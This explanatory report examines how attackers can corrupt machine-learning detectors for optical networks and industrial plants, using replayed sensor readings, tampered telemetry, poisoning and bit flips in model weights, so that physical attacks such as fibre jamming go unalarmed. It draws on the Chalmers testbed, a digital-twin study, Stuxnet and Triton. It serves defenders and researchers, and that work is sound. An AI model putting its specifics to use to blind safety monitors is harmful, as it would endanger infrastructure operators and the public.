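# Attacks on the computers that run machine-learning detectors, and the physical attacks they hide

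## What a machine-learning detector does and what it depends on

A machine-learning detector is a computer program that reads measurements from equipment and raises an alarm when they resemble the traces of an attack. Engineers build detectors for power grids, water plants, vehicles and optical networks because these all produce more measurements than people can read. A detector consists of a feed of data from the equipment, a trained model, and a threshold that turns the model's output into alarm or no alarm. Engineers train the model rather than writing its rules by hand. They give a training algorithm past measurements, often with labels for normal and attacked periods, and the algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's output fits the data.

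The detector is meant to catch physical attacks, which target the monitored equipment or process, for example by jamming a fibre or overdriving a pump. But the detector runs on its own computer, and an attacker can target that computer's memory, processor, software, model file or data pipeline. This is a computing-layer attack, and if it makes the detector fail, a physical attack can go unreported. In *Resilient Machine Learning for Networked Cyber Physical Systems*, Olowononi, Rawat and Liu (2021) surveyed systems in which computers monitor and control physical equipment, and argued that the learning algorithms that secure such systems must themselves be resilient. This is demanding because many things have to work for a single alarm to be correct.

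### The Chalmers testbed and its attacks

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, working with Telecom Italia, have built a family of detectors for optical networks. These networks carry data as laser light through glass fibre, with many channels side by side at different frequencies. The detectors look for attacks that degrade a connection but leave it running. Such attacks are harder to notice than a cut fibre, which makes the signal disappear.

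Furdek, Natalino and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning for Optical Network Security Monitoring*, describe a testbed of commercial equipment with six switching nodes, one amplifier node and ten links. Two channels of 200 gigabits per second passed through the amplified link, where the team staged its attacks. The receivers reported one record per minute for 24 hours of normal operation, 1,440 records per channel, and then for as long again under each of six attack conditions. The six are three techniques at a light and a strong setting:

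- **In-band jamming** puts a weak laser signal inside the frequency band of one channel, where no filter can separate it from the data. The team used a tenth of the channel's own power for the light attack and a fifth for the strong one. That was enough to leave between a few and many thousands of data blocks per minute beyond the reach of the receiver's error correction.
- **Out-of-band jamming** uses a stronger signal at a neighbouring frequency, at twice or about seven times the channel's power. The amplifier has a fixed output to divide among all the light that enters it, so every legitimate channel on the link gets less.
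- **Polarization scrambling** adds no light at all. A device squeezes the fibre 136,000 times a second and so changes the light's polarization, the direction in which its electric field oscillates. A modern receiver uses two polarizations at once to carry data and separates them with a digital filter, which, as *Spectrally and Power Efficient Optical Communication Systems* (2018) explains, it updates frequently to follow changes. The squeezing outruns the updates and errors arrive in bursts, while the signal's power and frequency stay as they were.

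Furdek and colleagues concluded that simple limits on individual measurements cannot detect these attacks reliably, and that even an expert would find the cause of an anomaly extremely hard to identify. In the recordings, the rate of bit errors before correction rose markedly under in-band jamming, barely changed under out-of-band jamming, and fluctuated under polarization scrambling. Received power and the signal-to-noise ratio varied very little in any condition. A trained model can combine small deviations across many measurements, and the researchers' neural network separated normal from attacked records in the test data without an error.

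That perfect result comes from one testbed and one day of recording per condition, so the training and test records are very similar. In a harder test, Knapińska and Furdek (2025) left one attack type out of training and then tested the model on it (*Experimental Analysis of Adaptive ML Classifiers for Dynamic Detection*). Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attack records and the share of normal records that the model classifies correctly, fell to between 0.82 and 0.94.

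### From the light in the fibre to a score

The receiver turns the incoming light into an electrical signal and samples it, typically twice per transmitted symbol. According to *Advanced Digital Signal Processing Techniques for High-Speed Optical Communications Links* (2019), it then corrects delays and gain, estimates how far the fibre has spread the light out in time, recovers the transmitter's clock, runs the adaptive filter and recovers the frequency and phase of the carrier. Along with the data, the receiver reports measurements of the channel's health, including error rates before and after correction, power, frequency and signal-to-noise ratio. Most are given as a minimum, a maximum and an average over the minute, for a total of 31 numbers per record. The converters and the receiver's built-in software must be sound, because no later step has access to the light itself.

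A monitoring server collects each receiver's reported measurements, called telemetry, every minute over NETCONF, a standard protocol for managing network equipment. The record must arrive complete, unaltered, on time and under the right channel's name. If yesterday's record is sent again today, it is wrong even though its measurements are genuine, because they are out of date.

*Storage.* The server writes the record to a database and then calls the detector. Some detectors also read earlier records from that database, and some continue to learn from it. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (Knapińska and Furdek, 2026) addresses how a continually updated model can lose the ability to recognise an attack that has not appeared for a while. Their program checks the model's accuracy on every batch of 100 records. If accuracy drops below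 a set level, such as 90 per cent, the program replaces normal records in the batch with stored attack records until there are equal numbers of each, then updates the model on that batch. An old record can therefore alter the current model, so the database must be intact as far back as the program reads.

Feature calculation turns measurements into features, the numbers the model takes as input. The Chalmers team's software standardizes each measurement by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the usual size of the measurement's fluctuations. The average and standard deviation used in operation have to match the ones used in training. If an error makes the stored standard deviation for received power ten times too large, every drop in power reaches the model at a tenth of its proper size, even though the model itself is undamaged.

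*The model in memory.* One of the networks that Knapińska and Furdek (2025), in *Explainable and Resilient ML-Based Physical-Layer Attack Detectors*, examined has a single layer of 100 artificial neurons between its inputs and its output. Each neuron multiplies every feature by a stored number, a weight, and adds up the products together with one more stored number, a bias. If the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero; otherwise it outputs the sum. For features x₁ to x₃₁, neuron j computes

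hⱼ = max(0, bⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼ₃₁x₃₁).

The output stage combines the 100 results in the same way, with its own weights, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. When an input rises, a positive weight raises the sum and a negative weight lowers it. With 31 inputs and one output, the network has 3,200 weights and 101 biases, which take up about 26 kilobytes at eight bytes each. Training produces only these numbers. Few of them mean anything to a person when read individually, so nobody would spot a wrong one by eye.

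Another of their models uses decision trees. A decision tree is a series of comparisons. For example, the program goes left if the received power is below a stored value and right otherwise, then compares another measurement, and continues until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. It adds the leaf numbers from many trees to get its score. The stored numbers that must be right are the choice of measurement at each branching, the value it is compared with, the links from one branching to the next, and the leaves. Trees can depend on few inputs. For light in-band jamming, this model appeared to depend on just six of the 31 features, while the neural network depended on many more.

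For each record, the processor does about 3,200 multiplications and about as many additions, using weights fetched from memory and following instructions in the program code and mathematical libraries. The weights, code, libraries and arithmetic must all be correct, and the result must arrive in time to be useful. A model this small is rarely too slow on a machine that is working normally. Knapińska and Furdek measured under six milliseconds on a laptop to classify 100 records and update the network on them.

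### From the score to the operator

The threshold is the value at which a score becomes an alarm. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.51 flags the record as an attack and a score of 0.49 does not. The threshold is also a stored number, and changing it affects every decision. Decisions also depend on where the scores lie relative to the threshold. In the detectors that Knapińska and Furdek analysed, the score starts at about 0.1 before the measurements raise or lower it, so the model reports no attack if the measurements barely change the score.

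Two quantities describe how often the result is right. The team's one-class support vector machine, a model that trains on normal records alone and flags whatever falls outside the region they occupy, missed 5.3 per cent of attack records and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent of normal ones. Applied to 1,000 attack records and 9,000 normal records, those rates give these counts:

| | Flagged as attack | Passed as normal | Total |
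|---|---|---|---|
| Attack records | 947 | 53 | 1,000 |
| Normal records | 153 | 8,847 | 9,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 947 ÷ 1,000, or 94.7 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags, here 153 ÷ 9,000, or 1.7 per cent. Judging a detector requires both measures. A detector that flagged nothing would be 90 per cent accurate on these records, but its recall would be zero.

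Reducing missed attacks usually increases false positives. Furdek and colleagues also tried a clustering method, and a change in its settings cut missed attacks from 13.9 to 7.3 per cent but raised false positives from 26.9 to 45.9 per cent. Even a false-positive rate of 1.7 per cent is a burden in practice, because at one record per minute it produces about 24 false flags per channel per day.

The team therefore added a second threshold, on the number of flagged records within a time window. If a single flag among ten records is enough for an alarm, the chance of a false alarm in an attack-free window is 1 − 0.983¹⁰, or about 16 per cent. If an alarm requires three flags, the chance falls to 0.063 per cent, but detection takes longer. The probability of an alarm is 86 per cent after three attack records, 99 per cent after four and 99.9 per cent after five. At one record per minute, this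 means a few minutes of undetected jamming at most.

This calculation treats each minute's error as independent of the one before. That may be reasonable for noise, but not for a corrupted weight or a frozen data feed, which can produce the same miss minute after minute. In that case, a longer window does not restore the alarm.

The alarm has to reach someone or something that can act on it. *Optical Network Security Management* (Furdek, Natalino and colleagues, 2021) describes an architecture in which one program picks a quick countermeasure, such as rerouting the traffic, and another passes the location and type of the attack to the company's security staff, who send a crew to remove the attacker's device. The connection to those programs and the display in the control room must be intact, and the staff must still believe the alarms.

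### Adversarial examples, poisoning and computing-layer attacks

An attacker can prevent the detector from raising an alarm in several ways, which writers on the subject often confuse. These methods differ in what the attacker changes and when, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

An adversarial example is an input crafted so that an intact model misclassifies it. Someone jamming a fibre could adjust the laser's power and frequency until the resulting measurements fall on the normal side of the model's threshold, and the detector would raise no alarm. The receiver's measurements would still be accurate and the model's weights unaltered, so checking the computer for damage would not reveal the attack.

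Training-data poisoning takes place before deployment. For example, an attacker might add a day of data recorded during light jamming to the training set, labelled as normal. The training algorithm would work as designed and produce a model that accepts light jamming. Comparing the file on the detector's disk with the file that came out of training would not reveal the poisoning, because the two are identical.

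In a computing-layer attack, the model may have been sound when it passed its tests. The attacker later corrupts the running system by changing a weight in memory, the threshold, a library, the standardization constants, or the incoming records.

Papers describe tampering with telemetry in different terms. Knapińska and Furdek use "poisoning" for tampering with input measurements to keep a detector from raising the alarm, while Olowononi and colleagues write broadly of attackers who tamper with "the data or the input". This report counts tampering with telemetry inside the detector's own pipeline as a computing-layer attack, even if the attacker chooses the false values to suit the model, because the record no longer matches what the receiver measured. If the attacker instead shapes the light that reaches the receiver, the record still matches the measurement, and this report calls the attack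 an adversarial example.

An attacker who tampers with an optical fibre connection may also tamper with the data used to monitor it. In *Optical Layer and Quantum Digital Twins for Enhancing Secure Autonomous Network Operation*, Ruiz and Velasco (2025) simulated an attacker who intercepts a connection partway along its route and transmits altered data onward. Their monitoring software can detect this because it estimates from the received signal how far the light has travelled, and the estimate is shorter than the full route. When the simulated attacker also reshaped the signal samples inside the monitoring pipeline, the estimate returned to its normal range.

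Detectors that keep learning while in use also blur the line between computing-layer attacks and poisoning. If an intruder relabels attack records in the telemetry database, the next legitimate update can train the detector on the false labels and corrupt its weights. This is still a computing-layer attack, because the intruder corrupts the data pipeline of a running detector. It is hard to find because the weights are supposed to change, so a mismatch with the originally installed file is not evidence of an attack.

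## Why a physical attack goes unnoticed when the detector is compromised

A corrupted detector does harm when someone attacks the equipment it monitors, because no alarm sounds and the staff carry on as usual. The corruption itself does not affect the equipment. The fibre still carries traffic and the pump still turns, and if nobody attacks either of them, the corruption may never do any harm.

Staff act on alarms. Without one, they have no reason to check the records of one channel for one particular minute, so in practice they assume that nothing is wrong. Attacks are rare, so this assumption is correct on almost every day, whether or not the detector works. An attacker who can time both the attack on the detector and the physical attack needs the detector to fail only during the physical attack.

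The Chalmers detectors report "no attack" by default, so the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In the models that Knapińska and Furdek trained on a single type of jamming, no measurement pointed strongly towards "no attack". Models trained on all the attacks together did depend on particular measurements, such as the received frequency, to reach that result, but the output was the same. Scores range from 0 to 1, so a detector whose threshold has been corrupted to 1.1 reports "no attack" for every record. On a day without attacks, it looks like a healthy detector with no false alarms.

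Staff's trust in a detector also makes it worth attacking. In *Silent Blindness*, Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues (2026) make this point about detectors that use a processor's event counters to look for malware. They note that a fault in the part of the processor that predicts a program's branches only slows the program down, while a fault in the detector can let malware run labelled "benign".

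Experience does not teach operators to stop trusting a detector that raises no alarm, because attacks are rare. Suppose a plant suffers one ten-minute attack a year. An operator who always assumes all is well is right in 52,559 of the year's 52,560 ten-minute periods, even with the detector switched off.

A deliberate attack differs from an ordinary breakdown in its timing. If a detector fails for one hour a year at random, and a ten-minute physical attack also happens at random, the probability that they overlap is about 70 in 525,600, or one in 7,500. An intruder who starts both can make them overlap every time. Ten minutes is 0.002 per cent of a year, so disabling the detector for that long would barely change its uptime or average accuracy. The intruder does need access to both systems and a way to tell that the detector has really failed before starting the physical attack. This is hard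 to do, and in one of the historical cases below, the attackers exposed themselves while still working on the protective system.

### A detector that scores once a minute

A hypothetical detector scores one record a minute and raises an alarm for every score above its threshold. Its recall is 0.9 per score and its false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent. An intruder then corrupts it so that its recall falls to 0.05 and its false-positive rate stays the same.

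| | Intact | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Recall per score | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| False alarms per year | 526 | 526 |
| Expected alarms during a ten-minute attack | 9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of no alarm in ten minutes, if scores are independent | 0.1¹⁰, one in ten billion | 0.95¹⁰, about 0.60 |
| Chance of no alarm in ten minutes, if the detector always flags some attacks and never flags the rest | 0.10 | 0.95 |

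A year has 525,600 minutes, almost all of them normal, so a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per minute produces about 526 false alarms a year, or ten a week. Chance alone moves the yearly total by about 23 in either direction, the square root of 526. One ten-minute attack should add only nine alarms, so nobody could tell from the total that those nine were missing.

After the corruption, the detector takes 20 minutes on average to raise its first alarm, so a ten-minute attack is usually over by then. It raises an alarm in time in 40 per cent of attacks, but usually only one, amid about ten false alarms a week. Staff who have spent months closing false alarms may close this one too. The Chalmers team's rule of three flags in ten minutes makes detection even less likely, because the corrupted detector reaches three flags in only 1.2 per cent of ten-minute attacks, while the intact one almost always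 does.

An attacker can also exploit the staff's impatience with false alarms. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues point out that a fault that raises the false-positive rate far enough may lead operators to distrust the detector and disable it. With an increase of five percentage points, the detector in the example would raise 73 false alarms a day.

### Why one in ten billion is the wrong figure

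The intact detector's figure of one in ten billion is unreliable because, like the Chalmers team's time-window figures, it is calculated as if each minute's error were independent. During a real attack, the laser's power, frequency and point of entry into the fibre may stay the same for all ten minutes. The ten records would then resemble one another, and a model that missed the first would probably miss the second.

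A detector can miss a larger share of one attack's records than another's, and an average over both attacks would hide the difference. In Knapińska and Furdek's results, a support vector machine, a model that separates normal from attack records by drawing a boundary between them, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.9998 on strong in-band jamming and 0.9368 on light in-band jamming. If nearly all its errors on light jamming were misses, as a default answer of "no attack" would suggest, it missed about one in eight light-jamming records and almost no strong-jamming records.

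Such clustering makes the detector much more likely to miss a whole attack. Suppose that it flags 99 per cent of records in four attacks out of five, and only 54 per cent in the fifth. Average recall is still 0.9, but the chance of missing every record in a ten-minute attack is now about 0.2 × 0.46¹⁰, or one in 12,000, which is more than 800,000 times the chance if scores were independent. In the extreme case, where the detector always flags nine attacks out of ten and never flags the tenth, the chance is one in ten. It cannot be higher, because missing all ten minutes requires missing the first, which has a probability of 0.1.

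Clustering also raises the corrupted detector's chance of missing the attack from 0.60 to as much as 0.95. With clustering, the gap between the two detectors is much narrower than in the independent case, but still wide. The intact detector fails to report at most one attack in ten, and the corrupted one fails to report at least six in ten.

These are averages over all attacks, but attackers choose their methods. Someone who knows that the detector is weak against light jamming will use light jamming, and gains little from also attacking the computer. A computing-layer attack helps most when the intact detector would reliably catch the physical attack, perhaps because the intended damage requires a strong signal or a large change in pump speed.

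### How many attacks it takes to notice the loss

A plant could in principle discover the lost recall by keeping score. Each time an attack occurs, someone records whether the detector flagged it, and after enough attacks the observed recall shows the decline. This requires labelled attacks, meaning attacks that somebody has confirmed by other means. Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues give a formula for the number of labelled observations:

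n ≈ 7.8 p(1 − p) / e²,

where p is the healthy rate and e is the change to be noticed. The formula follows from the ordinary scatter of a proportion. If a detector with recall p meets n attacks, the share it flags varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). To keep the risk of a false verdict of decline or improvement at 5 per cent, the observed share must lie at least 1.96 standard deviations from p before anyone draws a conclusion. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real change, the true change must exceed that limit by another 0.84 standard deviations. Together that makes 2.8 standard deviations, and 2.8² is about 7.8.

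For a fall of five points from a recall of 97 per cent, the formula gives

n ≈ 7.8 × 0.97 × 0.03 / 0.05² ≈ 91.

At one confirmed attack a month, 91 attacks would take seven and a half years, and few plants ever see that many. The attacks must also be separate, because 91 minutes of the same jamming signal are close to a single observation. The formula also gives too low a number, because it assumes the scatter of a detector at 97 per cent. Results at 92 per cent scatter more, and allowing for this raises the number to about 127.

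Smaller falls in the detection rate take far more labelled attacks to detect. A ten-point fall takes 23 and a one-point fall about 2,270. For a change of a tenth of a point, Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues say more than 70,000 are needed for any healthy rate between 1 and 99 per cent, and they note that a monitor in the field lacks labels.

A drop in the detection rate from 0.9 to 0.05 takes little data to notice, since two or three confirmed attacks without an alarm would make any engineer suspicious. But the plant still has to learn about those attacks from some source other than the detector, and the first attack may do the damage.

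False alarms are much easier to count than missed attacks, so lost recall can leave some trace on ordinary days. Nearly every record is normal, so a plant can estimate the false-positive rate from the total number of alarms without labelling anything. By the same formula, noticing a doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent takes about 7,800 records, or five and a half days at one a minute. It is also easy to notice when a detector stops raising alarms. The example detector averages ten false alarms a week, and if these come independently, the chance of a week without any is about one in 24,000. An intruder who sets the threshold where no record can reach it and leaves it there can therefore be noticed, if somebody watches for too few alarms as well as too many.

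Counting false alarms can miss corruption that is brief or that affects only some attack types. Brief corruption is hard to spot because 94 per cent of hours pass without a false alarm anyway, so one silent hour doesn't indicate a fault. Corruption can be selective because, as Knapińska and Furdek found, the most important measurements differ between attack types and between models. For their decision-tree model, received power mattered most for light in-band jamming, and the error rate before correction mattered most for strong in-band jamming. A fault affecting the measurements that matter most for one attack could therefore greatly reduce the detector's recall for that attack while barely changing its other answers, including its false alarms.

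### The optical connection with the wrong length

The intercepted connection described earlier, which Ruiz and Velasco simulated, combines a physical attack with an attack on the computing layer. Ruiz and colleagues at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona had presented this combination at an optical-communications conference in 2023.

The detector in this case is a digital twin, a software model that computes the signal the receiver should be getting from the real network. An optical transmitter encodes data by setting the amplitude and phase of the light, and each permitted combination corresponds to a point on a plane. Noise and distortion along the route spread these points into clouds at the receiver. The twin, called OCATA, predicts the centre and spread of the clouds with a chain of neural networks that model the fibre links and switching nodes on the route. Engineers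 can compare the prediction with the samples that the receiver reports. The shape of the clouds depends on the route, so another algorithm can use it to estimate how far the light has travelled.

In one simulated case, the connection is 800 km long and the attacker sits 720 km along it. The altered signal travels only the last 80 km, from the attacker's transmitter to the receiver, so the twin should place its source roughly 80 km from the receiver. The mismatch with the expected 800 km triggers a warning to the program that controls the network, which can start countermeasures.

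The attacker also alters the samples on their way to the twin. In the 800 km case, this made the clouds resemble those of the untouched connection. Ruiz and Velasco report that in simulations with distances from 80 to 2,000 km, the length estimates fell within the range expected without an attack. The warning disappeared without any change to the twin's neural networks or threshold, because the twin's only information about the connection came from the reported samples, which the attacker controlled.

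The simulation shows that the combination can work against this method of estimating length, under assumptions that favour the attacker. Ruiz and Velasco assume that the attacker can insert equipment with negligible disruption to the transmission, so that no loss-of-light alarm goes off. They also assume that the attacker has physical access to an intermediate site, possibly remote access to others, and access to the monitoring pipeline. On a real link, a short interruption during the insertion might bring a technician. If the two ends authenticated the data itself, that could expose the alteration regardless of the twin's output.

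Ruiz and Velasco concluded that OCATA needs further algorithms to detect attacks on the monitoring pipeline as well as interception. A later article from the same university, *Network digital twinning solutions to increase the security of multi-domain optical transport* (2026), addresses this need for connections that cross several operators' networks. It proposes joining the operators' separate models into one model of the whole route, while keeping each operator's information private, to detect data tampering combined with evasion of the model. The evidence for this defence also comes from simulation.

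### Stuxnet and the replayed readings

Attackers have used falsified readings against a real plant whose defenders did not use machine learning. Stuxnet was malicious software aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, which separated uranium isotopes in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed the intentions of Stuxnet's makers from its code and found two attacks, which many accounts treat as one.

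The earlier attack targeted the plant's protection system. The centrifuges were unreliable, so the plant had valves that isolated a failing machine and others that released excess gas pressure. Stuxnet took over the system's controllers, each of which could serve up to 984 centrifuges, and waited for particular process conditions. It then recorded the sensor values for 21 seconds and replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. The plant's control program kept running on the recorded values, but its commands no longer had an effect. The control-room screens and any alarm software received the same 21 seconds of normal operation while the malware closed valves and the real pressure rose.

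A trained detector connected to those controllers would also have received the recording, and an intact model has no basis for flagging normal readings. The exact repetition every 21 seconds would have been a clue, since real sensor noise does not repeat, but only software that compares readings over time could have detected it.

The second attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It raised them from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. In the next run, about a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up, which took fifty minutes. Communications of the ACM describes a replay that left the plant's operators unaware, without distinguishing between the two attacks. According to Langner, only the overpressure attack used the replay. The rotor-speed attack suspended the legitimate control program, so the controller's memory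 kept the last normal speeds, and any screen that read from it would have shown them. A frozen value would have looked right because rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation.

It is uncertain how much damage the false readings concealed. Langner notes that nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems international inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. Centrifuges also broke routinely. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, officials close to the inspectors put failure rates at up to ten per cent a year, and the plant's design allowed staff to replace broken machines quickly. Stuxnet is good evidence that capable attackers thought false readings worth a great deal of engineering, but weaker evidence of what those readings achieved.

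### Triton and the safety controllers

In August 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. These controllers stop the process when temperature, pressure or another quantity becomes dangerous, and they work separately from the controllers that run the plant day to day. SANS, a security training organisation, says attackers might target them either to force an unnecessary shutdown or to prevent a necessary one. Preventing a necessary shutdown would let an accident or a later physical attack become a disaster, much as a corrupted detector lets jamming continue.

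Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* relays the security company FireEye's finding that attackers gained remote access to an engineering workstation and used it to reprogram the safety controllers. Their software, Triton, could also hide evidence of the attack. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, records that Triton would return a controller to normal running if the malware failed, and would overwrite the malicious program with invalid data if the controller did not recover in time.

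The concealment did not work. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that a validation check on the controllers' code failed, the safety system shut the process down, and investigators then found the malware. FireEye traced the shutdown to a check between redundant units in the controllers. The attackers had damaged the safety system before any physical attack took place, and that damage led to the malware's discovery.

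Dark Reading's *Industrial Safety Systems in the Bullseye* reports that investigators found no exploit designed to cause physical damage at the plant. Triton is therefore a precedent for attacking a safety system, but not for hiding a physical attack. In that incident, the refinery's controllers stopped the process when their check failed. A detector for an optical network usually can't stop the traffic, so if its program fails, the traffic keeps flowing and operators lose a source of alarms.

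### When something else catches the attack

The detector is rarely the only obstacle, so losing it matters most for attacks that nothing else would reveal. The chance that an attack goes unnoticed is the chance that the detector misses it, multiplied by the chance that everything else then misses it too. With the corrupted detector from the example, the first chance is about 0.60. If other alarms and the staff would catch nine out of ten of the remaining attacks in time, the overall chance drops to about 0.06. If they all depend on the telemetry that the attacker has falsified, it stays near 0.60.

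Operators can often notice strong attacks on an optical network without a machine-learning detector. Receivers report a cut fibre without a trained model, and customers would notice the worst error rates in the Chalmers recordings of in-band jamming. The team's lighter attacks are harder to notice because a handful of uncorrected blocks can look like ordinary wear. An operator who loses the detector will still learn of most outages, but may not learn that someone has fitted a device to the fibre and is testing what it can do.

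*Physical protection* can limit damage even when no alarm is raised, but it can also leave the attack undiscovered. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the control-room screens show, and a computing-layer attack cannot change the spring. Pressure relief at Natanz depended instead on electronic pressure controllers. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet falsified the calibration of their sensors, so that every pressure looked normal and the relief valves stayed shut. Stuxnet's rotor-speed attack did not interfere with the protection system, which would have isolated the broken machines and vented the excess gas. This would have reduced the damage, but the engineers still would not have known why so many machines were breaking at once.

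People on site can sometimes notice an attack without relying on the detector's data. Langner thinks that staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 or more machines slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. But someone must be there during the attack, know the normal sound, and suspect more than a mechanical fault. Staff at Natanz would have found it hard to suspect more, because the protection system's display routinely marked failed centrifuges with grey dots. An unstaffed amplifier site on a fibre route has nobody to hear an attack, and a technician sent out after a customer complains will probably arrive long after a ten-minute attack has ended.

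## Hardware faults that lower a model's accuracy

A computer stores a detector's weights, biases and threshold as bits in memory chips, and its processor calculates with the values it reads from them. If one of these bits changes, the program usually keeps running without an error message, but the detector's scores may never again reach the threshold. An attacker can change bits in memory or disturb the processor during the calculation. Researchers have done both in the laboratory, mostly to models that recognise images.

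### What one flipped bit does to a number

A bit flip changes a stored 0 to 1, or a 1 to 0, without a legitimate write. The damage depends on the number format and the bit's position. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) compares image classifiers whose weights use four formats, including 16-bit floating point and 8-bit integers.

A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form a whole number e, and ten bits for the digits after the point, called the mantissa m. Its value is

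(−1)ˢ × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵ × 1.m.

For 0.5, e is 14, or 01110 in binary, because 2⁻¹ = 0.5. If the first of these five bits flips, 01110 becomes 11110, which is 30, and the number becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flips elsewhere in the same number do far less:

| Bit that flips in 0.5 | Value afterwards |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| First exponent bit | 32,768 |
| Second exponent bit | 0.002 |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
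| First mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Last mantissa bit | 0.5005 |

Most trained weights are vulnerable because they are smaller than 2, and the first exponent bit of every such number is 0. Flipping that bit to 1 multiplies a weight such as 0.5 or 0.01 by 65,536. It turns a weight between 1 and 2 into infinity or "not a number", a special code for undefined results. Any sum that includes "not a number" is also "not a number". Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, the test "is the score greater than the threshold?" is false for such a score, so a detector that relies on this test doesn't raise its alarm.

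A signed 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, and its first bit counts as −128. The number 5 is 00000101. Flipping the first bit turns it into 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. The program multiplies these integers by a stored scale to get the actual weights, so with a scale of 0.1 the weight goes from 0.5 to −12.3. The error is large but bounded, because a single flip can change an 8-bit integer by at most 128.

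### A corrupted weight in a small detector

Consider a hypothetical detector with three measurements, each scaled to run from 0 to 10: the error rate E, the variation in power within the minute V, and the received power P. It computes

score = 0.5E + 0.2V − 0.5P

and raises an alarm when the score is above 1. On a normal record with E = 2, V = 2 and P = 8, the score is −2.6. During an attack that raises the error rate and takes power from the channel, the values might be E = 9, V = 6 and P = 5. The score is then 3.2, and the alarm sounds.

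If the first exponent bit of the weight on received power flips, the weight changes from −0.5 to −32,768, and the same attack record scores about −163,834. The other two measurements can add at most 7, so the score can cross the threshold only if P is below 0.0002. The detector therefore misses every attack that leaves more light than that in the fibre. Below that level the fibre is practically dark, and the receiver reports the loss of light without any trained model.

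The same flip in the weight on the error rate changes it from 0.5 to 32,768. The normal record then scores about 65,532, and practically every record raises an alarm, which staff would notice within minutes.

With weights stored as 8-bit integers at a scale of 0.1, flipping the sign bit of the weight on the error rate changes it from 5 to −123 and silences the detector. A higher error rate now lowers the score, so the attack record scores −112, and no record with an error rate E above about 0.08 can raise an alarm. Flipping the sign bit of the weight on received power changes it from −5 to 123, and the staff receive far too many alarms.

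The Chalmers detectors are harder to silence in this way because their software subtracts the average from every measurement. A normal measurement is then below zero about as often as above it, so a linear detector with one enormous weight would flag roughly half of all normal records. A bias, however, is not multiplied by a measurement, so it pushes every score in the same direction. If a bias of −0.5 becomes −32,768, the detector never raises an alarm, whatever the measurements.

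### Chosen flips and random flips

Most random bit flips do little harm, because few bits matter as much as the first exponent bit, which is one of 32 bits in a 32-bit floating-point weight. Earlier simulations, cited in the GPUHammer paper described below, found that almost half the weights in an image classifier are vulnerable to a flip in this bit. Together these figures suggest that about one random flip in 64 would do serious damage.

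Models with 8-bit weights withstand random bit flips better. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 64 random bits in each of five image classifiers and one spoken-command recogniser. Median accuracy barely changed in five of the six models.

Program code also tolerates most faults. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) reversed, one at a time, the 154,554 conditional jumps in a mathematics library that many models use. A conditional jump is a point where a program takes one of two paths depending on a condition. Only 85 reversals lowered an image classifier's accuracy, and another 148 made the program crash or hang. The rest had no visible effect.

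An attacker who can choose which bit to flip has a much better chance of causing damage, and the gradient shows in principle which bits matter. For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the model's output or error changes when that weight changes slightly. Multiplying it by the change a flip would make to the weight gives an estimate of the damage. In the small detector above, the gradient of the score with respect to a weight is the measurement that the weight multiplies. For the attack record, P is 5, so a flip in the last mantissa bit of its weight changes the score by about 5 × 0.0005, or 0.0025, and a flip in the first exponent bit changes it by about 164,000. In a network with several layers, the estimate holds only for small changes, so large flips also need a direct test. This method requires the weights and some suitable data. A defender has both and can use it to find the stored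 numbers that most need protection.

Small models may be less tolerant of random flips than the large models used in most experiments. Quantized models, which store their weights at low precision, often keep their biases as 32-bit integers. Abumandour and colleagues found that a flip in a typical bias changed the model's raw outputs by 65 to 12,000 times as much as a flip in a typical group of 8-bit weights, measured as the average squared change. Biases take up so little of a large image classifier's memory that random flips almost never hit them. In the smallest model, the speech recogniser with 22,600 parameters, they took up 9.7 per cent of the bits, and random flips reduced the model to chance accuracy in a third of the runs.

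If engineers stored the Chalmers network's weights as 8-bit integers and its 101 biases as 32-bit integers, the biases would take up about 11 per cent of the bits. In this respect the network would be more like the speech recogniser than like the large image classifiers, but its structure is different and nobody has reported this test on it.

### Lower accuracy on everything, or only on selected inputs

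An *untargeted* attack lowers a model's accuracy as far as possible on all inputs. A *targeted* attack changes the answers only for selected inputs, such as one class of images or any image with a particular mark on it, and leaves other answers correct. Yan and colleagues describe bit-flip attacks of both kinds, including one that changes the last layer of a network so that a mark chosen by the attacker controls the model's answer.

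Someone who wants to jam a fibre unnoticed would prefer a targeted attack, because the detector would miss that kind of jamming but still flag other attacks and raise its usual ten or so false alarms a week. An untargeted attack might stop the detector from flagging anything, or make it flag everything, and the staff can notice either by counting alarms.

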